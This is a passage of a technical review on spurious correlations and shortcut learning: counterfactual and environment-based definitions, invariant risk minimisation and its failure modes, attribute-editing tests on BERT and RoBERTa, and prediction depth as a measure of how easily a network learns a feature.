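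He then uses a toy grammar to show that uninformative words and counterfactual invariance do not imply each other. Suppose that 80% of pizza reviews are positive and 80% of sushi reviews are negative. "Pizza" is then informative, yet swapping the food never changes a review's sentiment. Conversely, suppose that "is delicious" and "isn't disappointing" are positive, "isn't delicious" and "is disappointing" are negative, and all four phrases are equally common. Half the phrases containing any given word are positive, so no single word is informative, but changing any one word reverses the sentiment.

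Perfect balance of this kind is so fragile that almost no natural dataset will have it. Eisenstein concludes that researchers should look for words that correlate with the label but would not change it under intervention, such as "pizza" but not "amazing". Identifying these words requires knowledge of the subject, in this case that the choice of food does not determine whether a review is positive, because word counts alone cannot show what an intervention would do.

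### Editing one attribute at a time

It is easier to find out whether a particular model relies on a cue. The usual method is to propose an attribute, edit it while keeping everything else the same, and measure how the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates all three steps.

In their system, a language model reads training examples without labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. On MNLI it produced 625 candidates. After removing duplicates and faulty code, Ravuru and Srivastava kept patterns that correlated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part, and selected the ten best. A second language model then rewrote examples so that the pattern disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a third model checked the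 meaning. For each accepted edit they computed

Δp = p(y | edited input) − p(y | original input)

where y is the label associated with the pattern. They counted a pattern as exploited if the average Δp was clearly negative, beyond a small threshold and statistically significant.

Keeping the label fixed avoids the problem with necessary cues. Deleting "not" would change the correct label, but rewriting "does not open" as "stays closed" removes the word and keeps the label. A model that relies on the sentence's meaning should barely change its prediction.

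BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained model of the same type, exploited six. Five of them show the range (the average changes appear to be BERT's):

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δp, in points | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Exploited | Exploited |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Exploited | Exploited |
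| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Exploited | Exploited |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise; "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Exploited | Not exploited |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not exploited | Not exploited |

The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model need not rely on a pattern that correlates strongly with the label in the data. The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are better evidence for this. The average change in the last row is about as large as the one for negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples.

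On film reviews, the system found strongly correlated patterns such as "superb" and "stupid", but none of the 13 it could test counted as exploited. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are what the task measures. But if the edits kept the sentiment, they presumably replaced one negative word with another, which would not change the output of a model that relies on negative words in general. The result suggests that the models don't depend on those particular words, but it does not settle Gardner and colleagues' complaint about "amazing".

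The method's weak point is that it can't always change one pattern alone. Reducing the overlap between two sentences, for example, requires replacing words, and the replacements have their own associations. When several patterns occurred in the same example, the system removed them together, so Ravuru and Srivastava treat Δp as an upper bound on what each contributes. On a dataset of online comments, interjections passed the test when removed along with other patterns, but failed it on BERT when removed by themselves. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct label, and in such cases a good model should change its prediction. The system never proposes attributes like topic or style, because they can't be expressed in a line of code.

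### Answer length in reward models

Length is an example of an attribute that can be hard to isolate. A reward model scores a language model's answers as a substitute for human judgement, and developers train the language model to earn high scores. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models that favour lists and needlessly long answers. A student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on Europe may then get tidy bullet points with little analysis.

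Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first stages of their system on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. Length was associated with preference in several parts of the collection, but not always in the same direction. In one part, Focus, length and formatting were associated with the rejected answers. They had no reward model to test at this stage, so these correlations in the preference data don't show that a model relies on length or formatting.

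In Joshi and colleagues' scheme, length belongs to different types depending on the request. Padding a correct answer with repetition doesn't improve it, so length is not sufficient for quality. If the user asks for the capital of France, a longer answer is no better than a short one, and length is close to irrelevant. If the user asks for a summary of under fifty words, length is part of the request, and a judge that ignored it would be wrong. A full proof is between these cases. It needs a certain number of words, but only because it needs its steps, and shortening it substantially will usually remove some of them. A test that compares the long and short versions would then measure the effect of missing content along with the effect of length.

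Gupta and colleagues' remedy fits the causal view of spuriousness. Their system writes criteria for each query, such as depth or conciseness, then scores the answer against them. However, they formally define a criterion as spurious if its covariance with true quality is close to zero. This definition isn't causal, so length would count as relevant wherever good answers happen to be long, even if the extra words didn't make them better.

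### Do causal features predict better in new settings?

The main practical argument for the causal definition is that causes should keep predicting the label when the setting changes. In theory, if a model has all the direct causes of the label and the mechanism producing the label stays the same, a predictor based on those causes has the lowest possible worst-case error, however much the other features shift. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tests whether predictors based on causes do better on real data.

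Nastl and Hardt took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from more than one domain, such as different regions or groups of people. They used published research and expert advice to sort the features of each task by their causal relation to the label. For diabetes, the clear causes were education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet were "arguably causal", because a diagnosis also changes how people live. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, because they are consequences of diabetes. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different feature sets and tested them in the original domain and a new one.

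Models with all the features had the best accuracy in both domains on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. In seven tasks they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new domain than models with only the clear causes. In seven tasks, the clear causes predicted so little that models using only them mostly gave the most common label. In the five tasks whose features included consequences of the label, adding those consequences to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain. The one odd result came from a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where dropping the skill being tested helped, although skill is surely a cause.

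Some of this reflects how much information the features carry, not whether they are causal. For hospital mortality, the clear causes were only five of 7,491 features, and almost any model would do worse without the rest. The wider "arguably causal" sets came much closer to matching all features. *When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues) compared the same three kinds of feature set. With a standard method based on decision trees, accuracy in new domains was 69.92% for clear causes, 76.72% for arguable causes and 77.00% for all features. With a neural network, the arguable causes did slightly better than all features, at 73.84% against 73.29%.

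Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of extra features to hidden confounders, unrecorded variables that influence both the features and the label and whose distribution differs between domains. For example, if unrecorded local living costs affect both people's jobs and their incomes, the relation between job and income will differ from place to place. Rent doesn't cause income, but it carries information about living costs, so accounting for it can make the relation between job and income more stable.

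Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, dispute what the experiment tested. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features labelled causal, such as birthplace and race in the income task, had the least stable relation to the label, while many non-causal features hardly shifted at all. This suggests to them that the causal labels were wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders, which would violate the theory's assumptions. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory either, but they doubt that ordinary tabular data meet its conditions. The disagreement is partly about who carries the burden of proof, and a developer choosing features must work with imperfect causal knowledge, as Nastl and Hardt did.

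Machlanski and colleagues also give an artificial case in which the causal predictor wins. They generate the label as

y = a·x + s·(b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r stands for several non-causal ones. In training s is 1. If s is still 1 in the test data, the model with all features does better, and if s is −1, the model with x alone does. As written, though, the equation computes y from r as well as from x. What makes r dangerous here is that its coefficient changes sign, not that it lacks influence on the label.

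Kostin and colleagues studied when causal knowledge helps a developer who has plenty of old data and a few labelled examples from the new domain. In their skin-cancer model, the two patient populations differ in skin tone, which alters one of the symptoms. The other symptom may or may not have shifted. Causal knowledge narrows the choice to two predictors, one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom. They prove, for linear models, that choosing reliably between two predictors takes on the order of 1/Δ new examples, where Δ is the difference between the predictors' average squared errors in the new domain. Large shifts tend to make Δ large, so a handful of examples may be enough. If the shift is small, no method can choose reliably between the predictors with so few examples, and causal knowledge may not help. If the second symptom has not shifted, the predictor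 that includes it is better, even though the symptom is an effect of the disease.

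## Spurious as unstable across environments

Whether to use the second symptom therefore depends on whether its relation to the disease has shifted. Many machine-learning researchers define spuriousness by this kind of shift. Arjovsky and colleagues informally describe spurious correlations as those that people do not expect to stay the same.

### Stable and unstable features

Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, give a formal criterion. Let E be the environment an example comes from, such as a hospital, a country or a year. A feature X is stable with respect to the label Y if Y is independent of E given X, which means that

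P(Y | X, E = e) is the same for every environment e.

A feature is stable if the probability of each label, given the feature's value, is the same in every environment, and unstable if these probabilities differ. When a feature is stable, knowing which environment an example came from adds no information about the label once the feature's value is known. Among the coloured digits, the label suggested by the shape is correct 75% of the time in all three environments, so shape is stable. The probability that a red digit has label 1 is 80%, 90% and 10% in the three environments, so colour is unstable.

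A stable feature need not be useful, because a feature unrelated to the label meets the criterion if the label is equally common in every environment. A core feature can also be unstable. Suppose that 80% of the digits in a new environment have label 1, but the digits with each label look the same as before. When the shape indicates label 1, that label is now correct 92% of the time instead of 75%. Similarly, a symptom is stronger evidence of a disease in hospitals where the disease is common.

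*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) defines spuriousness by comparing only the training and test data, and it conditions on the label rather than the feature. A feature x is core if P(x | y) is the same in both datasets, and spurious if it differs. Shape passes this test even when label frequencies change, but a cause of the label may fail it. If people in one country smoke more, smokers make up a larger share of its lung-cancer patients, even if smoking is equally dangerous everywhere. This definition therefore suits features that are effects of the label, while Eastwood and colleagues' criterion is better for causes.

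Other authors use the looser wording that a spurious cue correlates with the label in training but not in deployment. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, describe criteria that tracked the reward during training and become irrelevant after a shift. Developers can't check this until the model is in use, but they can detect some instability beforehand by comparing several training environments. The two wordings can also disagree. If a developer deploys the digit classifier on an equal mixture of the two training environments, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time both in training and in deployment. Colour is still unstable across the two environments, but the looser wording would not count it as spurious.

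Both wordings are relative to a named set of environments. Moonlight, for instance, may be a stable cue for the tide across a set of dark coasts but become unstable once the set includes a town with street lamps. Adding an environment can make a stable feature unstable, but never the reverse. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) accordingly notes that more sets of features tend to look invariant when there are few environments. Time matters in the same way as place. In *Spurious correlation, machine learning, and causality*, Moneda gives the example of a model that predicts which club a piece of Brazilian football news is about. A player's name is a good cue until the player changes clubs. The correlation is temporary, though not accidental, and whether it counts as stable depends on whether the environments cover one season or ten.

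### When an unstable coefficient still predicts well

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate instability with three equations, in which s is a variance that differs between environments:

X₁ = noise of variance s

Y = X₁ + noise of variance s

X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

X₁ causes Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. The best linear predictor of Y from both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(s + 1) and X₂ a weight of s/(s + 1). At s = 10 the weights are 1/11 and 10/11, and at s = 20 they are 1/21 and 20/21. A regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 for every s. Arjovsky and colleagues call the varying correlations spurious and write that they "would not generalize well to novel test environments".

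Their conclusion depends on which environments are coming. Take the predictor fitted at s = 10 and apply it elsewhere without refitting. Its weights add up to 1, so X₁ cancels out of the error and only the two noise terms remain. If the noise in X₂ has variance v, the average squared error is

(s + 100v) / 121

while the invariant predictor, which uses X₁ alone, has an error of s.

| Environment | Both features, fitted at s = 10 | X₁ alone |
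|---|---|---|
| s = 10, v = 1 | 0.91 | 10 |
| s = 20, v = 1 | 0.99 | 20 |
| s = 20, v = 24 | 20 | 20 |
| s = 20, v = 100 | 82.8 | 20 |
| s = 0.5, v = 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 |

At s = 20, refitting the outdated weights would reduce the error only from 0.99 to 0.95, while the invariant predictor's error is about twenty times as large. Although the invariant predictor's coefficient stays the same across environments, its error doubles between s = 10 and s = 20, while that of the supposedly fragile predictor rises by 9%.

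The predictor with both features does worse than the one with X₁ alone only when v exceeds 1.2 times s. At s = 20, the variance of the noise in X₂ must rise from 1 to more than 24 for this to happen. With v still at 1, the predictor with both features also does worse if s falls below 5/6, because X₁ alone is then very accurate. A developer who knows that s will stay between 10 and 20 and that v will stay below 12 should use both features, even though their coefficients are unstable.

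Arjovsky and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because they allow any change to the equation for X₂. Setting X₂ to the constant 1,000,000, for example, would make the prediction wrong by roughly 900,000. If such changes are possible, only the predictor based on X₁ has a bounded worst-case error. But Eastwood and colleagues point out that a stable predictor is unlikely to be the best one for any particular environment, since it leaves out informative cues.

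Given X₁, the average of Y is the same in every environment, but its variance, s, changes, so even X₁ is unstable by Eastwood and colleagues' criterion. With squared error, Arjovsky and colleagues' criterion requires only the average to stay the same, which Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes as a strictly weaker condition. The two criteria coincide for labels with only two values, because the average then determines the whole distribution.

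### Which environments count

If environments can change X₂ arbitrarily, then arguably they can change the label arbitrarily too. Imagine an environment in which people call cows "camels" and camels "cows". An animal's shape would then predict the wrong label, so shape is unstable too. If every possible distribution counts as an environment, any feature can be made unstable in this way, so every correlation is spurious and the word no longer distinguishes grass from any other feature. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) make the general point that adding a single irrelevant environment is enough to break an invariance that held in all the others.

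Defenders of the definition reply by restricting the set of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues start with a very broad set, including hypothetical conditions such as switching off the Sun, but admit only "valid" interventions. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations that generate the data, and it is valid if it creates no causal loops, leaves the average of Y given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the remaining variance of Y within a finite range. These conditions allow setting X₂ to a million but rule out swapping the labels.

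Under these rules, a predictor is invariant across all environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the label, so the relative definition agrees with the causal one. This is because the rules fix the average label given its causes and let everything else change, which makes the causes stable by assumption.

In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) instead call a correlation spurious if it fails under "natural" shifts, meaning those found in passively collected data. A stop sign with chipped edges is a natural shift, but a green stop sign is not, so a classifier may rely on the sign's red color even though repainting the sign would defeat it. This restriction brings the definition closer to what most developers worry about but makes it vaguer, since what appears in passively collected data depends on where and for how long people collect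 it. By contrast, *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) posits an "ideal" distribution that covers every relevant condition, observable or hypothetical, and concedes that this distribution is inaccessible in practice.

Somebody therefore has to choose the environments. David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper with Arjovsky, returns to this problem through philosophy in *Against All Likelihood* (2026). He starts from Robert Nozick's view that an objective fact is one that stays the same under all "admissible" transformations. Nozick did not think anyone could list these transformations in advance. On his account, scientists revise the list as they discover new facts, and the new list leads them to further facts. Lopez-Paz also cites Federica Russo, who finds no "golden recipe" for choosing environments in social science, and James Woodward, who holds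 that a claim of invariance is incomplete unless it specifies under which changes the relation is invariant.

Nozick's process suits physics, where experiments can show that a proposed invariance fails. Experiments can also correct a developer's list of environments, but part of that list depends on what the model is for. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines generalisation by the new test situations "we are interested in". A hospital that will use a model only on its own scanner is interested in fewer situations than a company that plans to sell it to hundreds of hospitals. The hospital can therefore be right to treat a mark left by the scanner as a stable cue, even if the company is right to treat it as unstable.

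### One classifier for every environment

Once someone has chosen the environments, a learner still has to find the stable features, which is hard when the input is an array of pixels. The method in Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, invariant risk minimisation, splits the model in two. A representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. Ordinary training chooses both parts to minimise the total error. Invariant risk minimisation adds a condition:

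minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

where w must also minimise Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) for this Φ in *every* training environment e.

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The condition means that changing w alone cannot lower the loss in any environment. Suppose Φ keeps only the colour of a digit. The best w for the first environment gives a red digit an 80% probability of having label 1, and the best w for the second gives it 90%. No single w is best in both, so this Φ fails. If Φ keeps only the shape, the best w gives the label indicated by the shape a 75% probability in both environments, so the condition holds. The method needs probabilities to detect the conflict over colour. If the classifier gave only labels and were judged only by accuracy, the best answer for a red digit would be "1" in both environments, and the conflict would not appear.

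Enforcing the condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment every time Φ changes. The practical version replaces w with multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty:

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

The slope is zero if making all the predictions slightly stronger or weaker would not reduce the error in that environment. λ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy. On the coloured digits, this version scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, where ordinary training had scored 17.1%. A network given only greyscale images scored 73.0% there. But Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the method's settings partly by how well they performed in the test environment, which a developer could not do before deployment.

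### How the method fails

The practical penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help. Kamath and colleagues show how badly this check can fail in a simplified version of the digits with one shape cue and one colour cue. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, while colour does so 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The exact method uses shape alone, but the rescaling version, given unlimited data, relies on colour even more than ordinary training does. Its predictor is overconfident when the cues agree and underconfident when they conflict. These errors cancel, so rescaling the predictions doesn't improve them in either environment.

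In a test environment where colour is right only 10% of the time, this predictor's squared-error loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for shape alone. Adding any number of training environments would not change this result, as long as colour is right more than 72% of the time in each. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on digits with these rates, the method did less badly, performing about as well as ordinary training.

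Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a different problem, this time with the exact method, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, each input combines stable features with d unstable ones. They avoid the word "spurious" because the label causes these unstable features and the correlation is arguably genuine. They prove that, if the features combine linearly, the method finds the best stable predictor only with more than d training environments.

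With fewer environments, unstable cues can combine into a feature that looks stable. Take two cues, A and B, each with independent noise of variance 1. In the first environment, A averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and B averages 3 and −3. In the second, A averages 3 and −3, and B averages 1 and −1. Each cue is unstable, but the sum A + B averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both environments, with the same noise. A classifier that uses the sum meets the condition and has a lower training error than one that uses only the stable features, so the method selects it. If both cues reverse in a third environment, the sum predicts the wrong animal. Each new training environment usually removes one degree of freedom from such combinations, but photographs vary in far more ways than a typical dataset has sources.

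For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the unstable features on nearly all the training data and uses them everywhere else, with a penalty close to zero. In an environment far enough from the training data, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model on almost every input, and it can be wrong nearly all the time if the unstable correlations reverse. The construction proves that the objective allows such a predictor, but not that training would produce one.

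Two environments were enough for the coloured digits because they differ in only one number, the rate at which colour agrees with the label, and every probability depends on that rate through a simple formula. Kamath and colleagues prove that almost any two environments are enough to identify all the invariant predictors if the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameters that distinguish the environments. The values of an analytic function on a short interval determine it everywhere. There is no guarantee that differences between hospitals or countries meet this condition. If the dependence is merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because a relation can hold throughout the observed range and change outside it.

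Lopez-Paz now concedes that the evidence for invariant risk minimisation's superiority over ordinary training was limited. Some recent results are more favourable. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created shortcuts in three collections of texts by three mechanisms: an effect of the label, a common cause, and selection. In one version, they inserted marker words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and never in the test. When the shortcut reversed, invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points across all nine combinations of collection and mechanism, but it also lowered within-distribution accuracy in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

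They then used the naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in biographies, and varied its strength between the training environments. When the correlation was reversed in the test, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 79% with the method and 43% without it. These are large gains, but the classifiers were linear layers on top of a fixed language model, and the test reversed the same correlation that the researchers had varied in training. The gains shrank when the cue carried some meaning. In film reviews with inserted actors' names, a strong penalty reduced the accuracy lost to misleading names from 18.6 to 4.9 points, but lowered overall test accuracy from 73.9% to 70.4%.

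### Testing for instability

A developer can look for unstable features without any special training method if the data record which environment each example came from. For a known cue, the developer can estimate its relation to the label in each environment and compare the estimates. For cues that nobody has thought of, the developer can train on all environments but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each environment. If performance drops sharply on a held-out environment, such as a hospital, the drop suggests that the model relied on something that doesn't hold there, though harder cases at that hospital could produce the same drop.

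Small differences between environments take many examples to detect. If a cue agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, about 100 examples from each will put the gap two standard errors from zero. If the rates are 80% and 82%, it takes roughly 3,000 from each. Formal tests can also reject stable features too often. Patel found that two natural designs rejected truly stable sets of features 49% and 100% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%. The comparison is also impossible for feature values that occur in only one environment. Where examples are scarce, researchers can merge similar environments, as *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* does in a study of genes, but this leaves fewer environments for detecting an unstable feature.

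A feature's instability can't be detected when the environments are too similar. Two random halves of a dataset have the same distribution, so every feature looks stable across them apart from sampling noise. Grunenwald and colleagues found that their method's accuracy when the shortcut was reversed tended to rise as the shortcut's strength differed more between the training environments. If the strength doesn't differ at all, the method reduces to ordinary training.

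A large number of environments doesn't guarantee the right kind of variety either. If ten hospitals all use the same brand of scanner, that scanner's marks will look like a stable sign of disease. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns more generally that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments do not vary the right nuisance factors. Patel separates two requirements that researchers often treat as one, though an experiment may meet one and not the other. For each effect of the label, some environment has to disturb its link to the label, or that effect can look stable. The environments also have to shift each cause of the label, or a set of features that omits a cause can look stable.

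Even when both conditions hold, more than one set of features can pass the test. Patel proves that the stable sets are exactly those that contain all the direct causes of the label and none of its effects, so a stable set can also include an irrelevant feature. Testing features one at a time can miss instability, since Kamath and colleagues construct two features that are each stable alone but unstable as a pair.

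Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting the data by some convenient variable to get more variety can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance of interest. Suppose, for example, that a developer divides patients by whether a doctor admitted them. If the disease affects admission, even a genuine cause of the disease may predict it differently in the two groups.

Grunenwald and colleagues report that, in earlier work on language inference, using a dataset's natural genres as environments brought little benefit, while environments built to differ in a known bias worked better. Some datasets have no natural divisions. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) build environments for reasoning problems, in groups that share the same logical structure. Anyone who builds environments this way must first decide which properties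 of a problem should vary and which should stay the same.

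## Why the same shortcut harms one model and not another

Whether a cue is stable depends only on the data, so it is the same for every model trained on them. Yet models trained on identical data can differ in how much they rely on a cue, as BERT and RoBERTa did on language inference. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) therefore include the model in the definition. They argue that a spurious feature is harmful only when it is easier for the model to learn than the core feature.

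### Harmful and benign features

Murali and colleagues start from the looser definition of a spurious feature, as a cue that predicts the label in training but not in the test data. They then write Ψ_M(X, y) for how difficult it is for a model M to predict the label y from the input X in the training data. A spurious feature s is harmful for M if

Ψ_M(X, y) < Ψ_M(X, y | do(s))

and benign otherwise. Here "do(s)" means that someone breaks the link between s and the label, for instance by putting cows and camels on grass and sand at random. If the task then becomes harder for the model, the link was making it easier.

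Difficulty has to depend on the model because the amount of information in the input does not determine it. An encrypted photograph of an animal contains all the information in the original, but an ordinary classifier could not identify the animal. Similarly, suppose a network is trained to tell even digits from odd ones, and each image has a number printed in the corner that is composite if the digit is even and prime if it is odd. The corner number predicts the label perfectly, but recognising primes is harder than recognising even digits, so the network will probably not learn to use the corner number.

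The same cue can also be easy for one model to learn and useless to another. In a second illustration, every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A multilayer perceptron, which has separate weights for each pixel position, can learn the rule "patch on the left means even". It then fails when the test images have patches in random places. A Deep Sets model cuts the image into pieces, processes each piece in the same way and combines the results without regard to their order. It can detect a patch but not its position, so the patch is benign for this model. Murali and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this example. A model that discards position may well be worse at recognizing the digits themselves.

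### Measuring difficulty by prediction depth

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* points out that there is no standard definition of an easy feature. Murali and colleagues mainly use *prediction depth*, which is roughly the number of layers a network needs before it settles on an answer. To compute it, they pass a sample of training images through the network and store each layer's output. They then pass a new image through and find the 29 stored images with the most similar outputs at each layer. The labels of these neighbours give that layer's prediction. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which the prediction no longer changes. In tasks with two labels, the depth is undefined if the neighbours are almost evenly split at any of the last three layers. This happens often early in training.

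In their main experiment, Murali and colleagues made each image by stacking two small pictures, with the core feature on the bottom and the spurious one on top. Both predicted the label perfectly in training. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on each combination of datasets, then blacked out the top half and measured accuracy on the core half. The numbers in brackets are the average prediction depths of the component datasets, and the accuracies are averages over four runs.

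| Spurious half | Core half | Accuracy on intact images | Accuracy on core half alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| Photographs of vehicles (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.50% |
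| Japanese characters, one class marked with a patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

When the spurious half was harder than the core half, losing the correlation at test time hardly lowered the network's accuracy. When the spurious half was easier, accuracy usually fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. A definition based only on distribution shift would treat the vehicles and the digits above the clothing alike, since both correlations are perfect in training and absent in the test, and accuracy on intact images doesn't distinguish them either.

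The result for the last pair is less clear because its standard deviation was 20 percentage points, so some runs relied much more on the core half than others. Murali and colleagues attribute this to the small gap in depth, 1.1 layers compared with 2.8 for the digits and Japanese characters. When two features are about equally easy, the random starting weights can determine which one the network learns. Calling the shortcut "harmful" then describes a tendency across runs and may not hold for every trained copy of the model.

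### Warning signs during training

Prediction depth can also reveal a harmful cue before anyone tests the model elsewhere. In chest X-rays, a drain is a cue for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), because doctors use drains to treat it. The average depth in a 121-layer network was 53 when all the diseased patients in the data had drains, and 75 when none did. The probability that the network ranked a random diseased patient above a random healthy one (the AUC) was 0.94 when the diseased patients had drains, compared with 0.74 when they didn't. Some of this difference may arise because doctors tend to drain larger collapses, which are presumably easier to see.

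In this network, a peak at the early layers appeared within the first pass through the training data. Murali and colleagues consider it suspicious because the diagnosis is difficult even for radiologists. An early peak alone does not prove that anything is wrong, because some tasks are easy.

They also trained a ResNet-18 on photographs in which 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. It scored 59.9% on test images with the backgrounds swapped. When they balanced the backgrounds in training, the prediction depths moved towards later layers and the test score rose to 80.2%.

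Later layers also contribute to the damage, however. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained some parts of a network on data with a shortcut and other parts on clean data, and found that no single block of layers accounted for all the lost accuracy. Early layers mainly encoded the spurious feature, while later layers mainly lost core features that a network trained on clean data would have kept. Prediction depth may therefore detect the cue early, but repairing the early layers might not remove the cue's effect.

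### Predictivity and availability

Ease of learning is only one reason a model relies on a cue. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained networks to name white shapes on a black background. They placed some of the squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right, and positioned the rest at random. When position matched shape in nearly all the training images, accuracy on a test set without this pattern fell almost to chance. But when position matched shape in about 40 to 67% of the training images, accuracy on the same test set was higher than after training without the pattern. O'Mahony and colleagues conjecture that a weak extra signal helps training find a better solution. Position was presumably just as easy to detect in both cases, and only its correlation with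 shape differed.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two causes of a model's reliance on a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature indicates the correct label in training, and *availability* is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In their artificial data, each input is a list of 100 numbers that combines two hidden features. They control a feature's predictivity by changing how far apart the two labels lie on it, and raise its availability by multiplying it by a larger number or passing it through fewer layers of scrambling.

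Since both features carry information, some reliance on the less predictive one can be correct. Hermann and colleagues therefore measure reliance as the difference between how closely the model's answers follow the shortcut and how closely they follow the core feature. They then subtract the reliance of the best possible classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

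When the shortcut and the core feature were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on whichever was more available. If a feature's advantage in availability was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This happened, for example, when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, but the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature. Linear models showed relatively little of this bias, but a single hidden layer with a non-linear function was enough to produce it.

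Their theory suggests how the two causes combine. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ its average distance from the midpoint between the labels, measured in standard deviations. In an approximation for very wide two-layer networks with a common non-linear function (the ReLU), the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The output would therefore be more sensitive to the less accurate feature once its amplification exceeded about 1.24 times the other's. The derivation relies on several simplifications, so that figure is at best a rough guide. In the same analysis, a linear network has no bias towards the more available feature.

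In images, a feature's availability can depend simply on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a ResNet-18 favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less reliable. This may help explain why models rely on backgrounds, which often fill most of the picture. On Waterbirds, the team kept the bird 99% predictive and varied how well the background predicted the label. The network's accuracy depended on the background far more than an optimal classifier's would. That result alone shows only that something besides predictivity affects the network, but altering the images gave better evidence that the other factor is availability. Covering more of the background, enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings.

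The two causes are not entirely independent in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability in a trained network and finds that it increases with the shortcut's correlation with the label. When there are several shortcuts, the measure misses those that the network learns later. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) instead defines a shortcut by comparing two features directly. One is a shortcut with respect to the other if the model wrongly relies on it more when they conflict.

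The training algorithm also affects how much a shortcut harms a model. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares two common algorithms, SGD and Adam, on artificial data with a complex core feature and a simple spurious one. Networks trained with Adam had higher test accuracy and represented the core feature better. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* reports that larger training steps make networks more robust to spurious correlations. So the "model" M in Murali and colleagues' formula has to include the training procedure as well as the architecture.

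### When a stronger shortcut helps

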